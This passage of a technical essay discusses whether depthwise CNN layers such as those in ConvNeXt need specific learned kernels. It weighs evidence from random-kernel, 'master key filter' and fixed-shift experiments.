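This algebra doesn't carry over directly to depthwise layers, where each input channel has only one kernel. The pointwise layer that follows receives *K*<sub>j</sub> ∗ *X*<sub>j</sub>. It can scale this output, but it can't add a second kernel's response to the same signal unless another channel carries a copy of that signal. MobileNetV2 can produce such copies because each of its blocks begins with a pointwise layer that widens the input before the depthwise convolution. ConvNeXt blocks apply the depthwise convolution first, so copies would have to come from earlier blocks.

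Kernel size matters too. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the loss from random kernels grows as kernels go from 3×3 to 9×9, though it shrinks again with more filters to combine. Large learned kernels vary mostly near the centre, while independent random weights vary equally everywhere. Mixing doesn't change this, because if every weight has variance σ², a combination has the variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_j W_{i,j}^2$$

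at every position, at least for mixing weights chosen without regard to the random values. They conclude that the advantage of large learned kernels probably lies in where the weights are concentrated and not in highly specific patterns. Trockman and colleagues' ConvMixer experiment, in which random kernels with realistic covariance did nearly as well as trained ones, points the same way.

The master key filters still need to be compared with random kernels in networks trained around each set. Babaiee and colleagues tested eight random kernels only in networks that were not trained further, and in the experiments where the rest of the network trains, the alternatives were all learned kernels. Judging by Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet results, a ConvNeXt trained around random kernels might lose several points, or more given its 7×7 grid. One trained around smooth random kernels with a concentrated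 centre might lose less. The value of the eight particular shapes is the difference between 82.7% and the unknown accuracy of such a network, and it may be quite small.

No independent group seems to have replicated the eight-filter result by October 2026, and the follow-up by Lindeberg shares two authors with the original. The closest new evidence comes from a medical network. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud, 2026) replaced learned depthwise kernels with fixed shifts, which are kernels with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Such a kernel only moves its channel by one pixel or leaves it in place.

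One experiment on a two-dimensional endoscopy task replaced between 29% and 84% of the kernels with fixed shifts, in five configurations with five seeds each. The configurations did not differ significantly, and all of them did better than a network with only fixed shifts. Five seeds can't rule out small differences, but the network needed some learned kernels and could do without many others. The shifts detect neither edges nor spots, and two different 3×3 shifts have a centred cosine of −0.125. When the rest of a network can adapt to the new kernels during training, a successful replacement is therefore poor evidence that the old and new kernels were alike.
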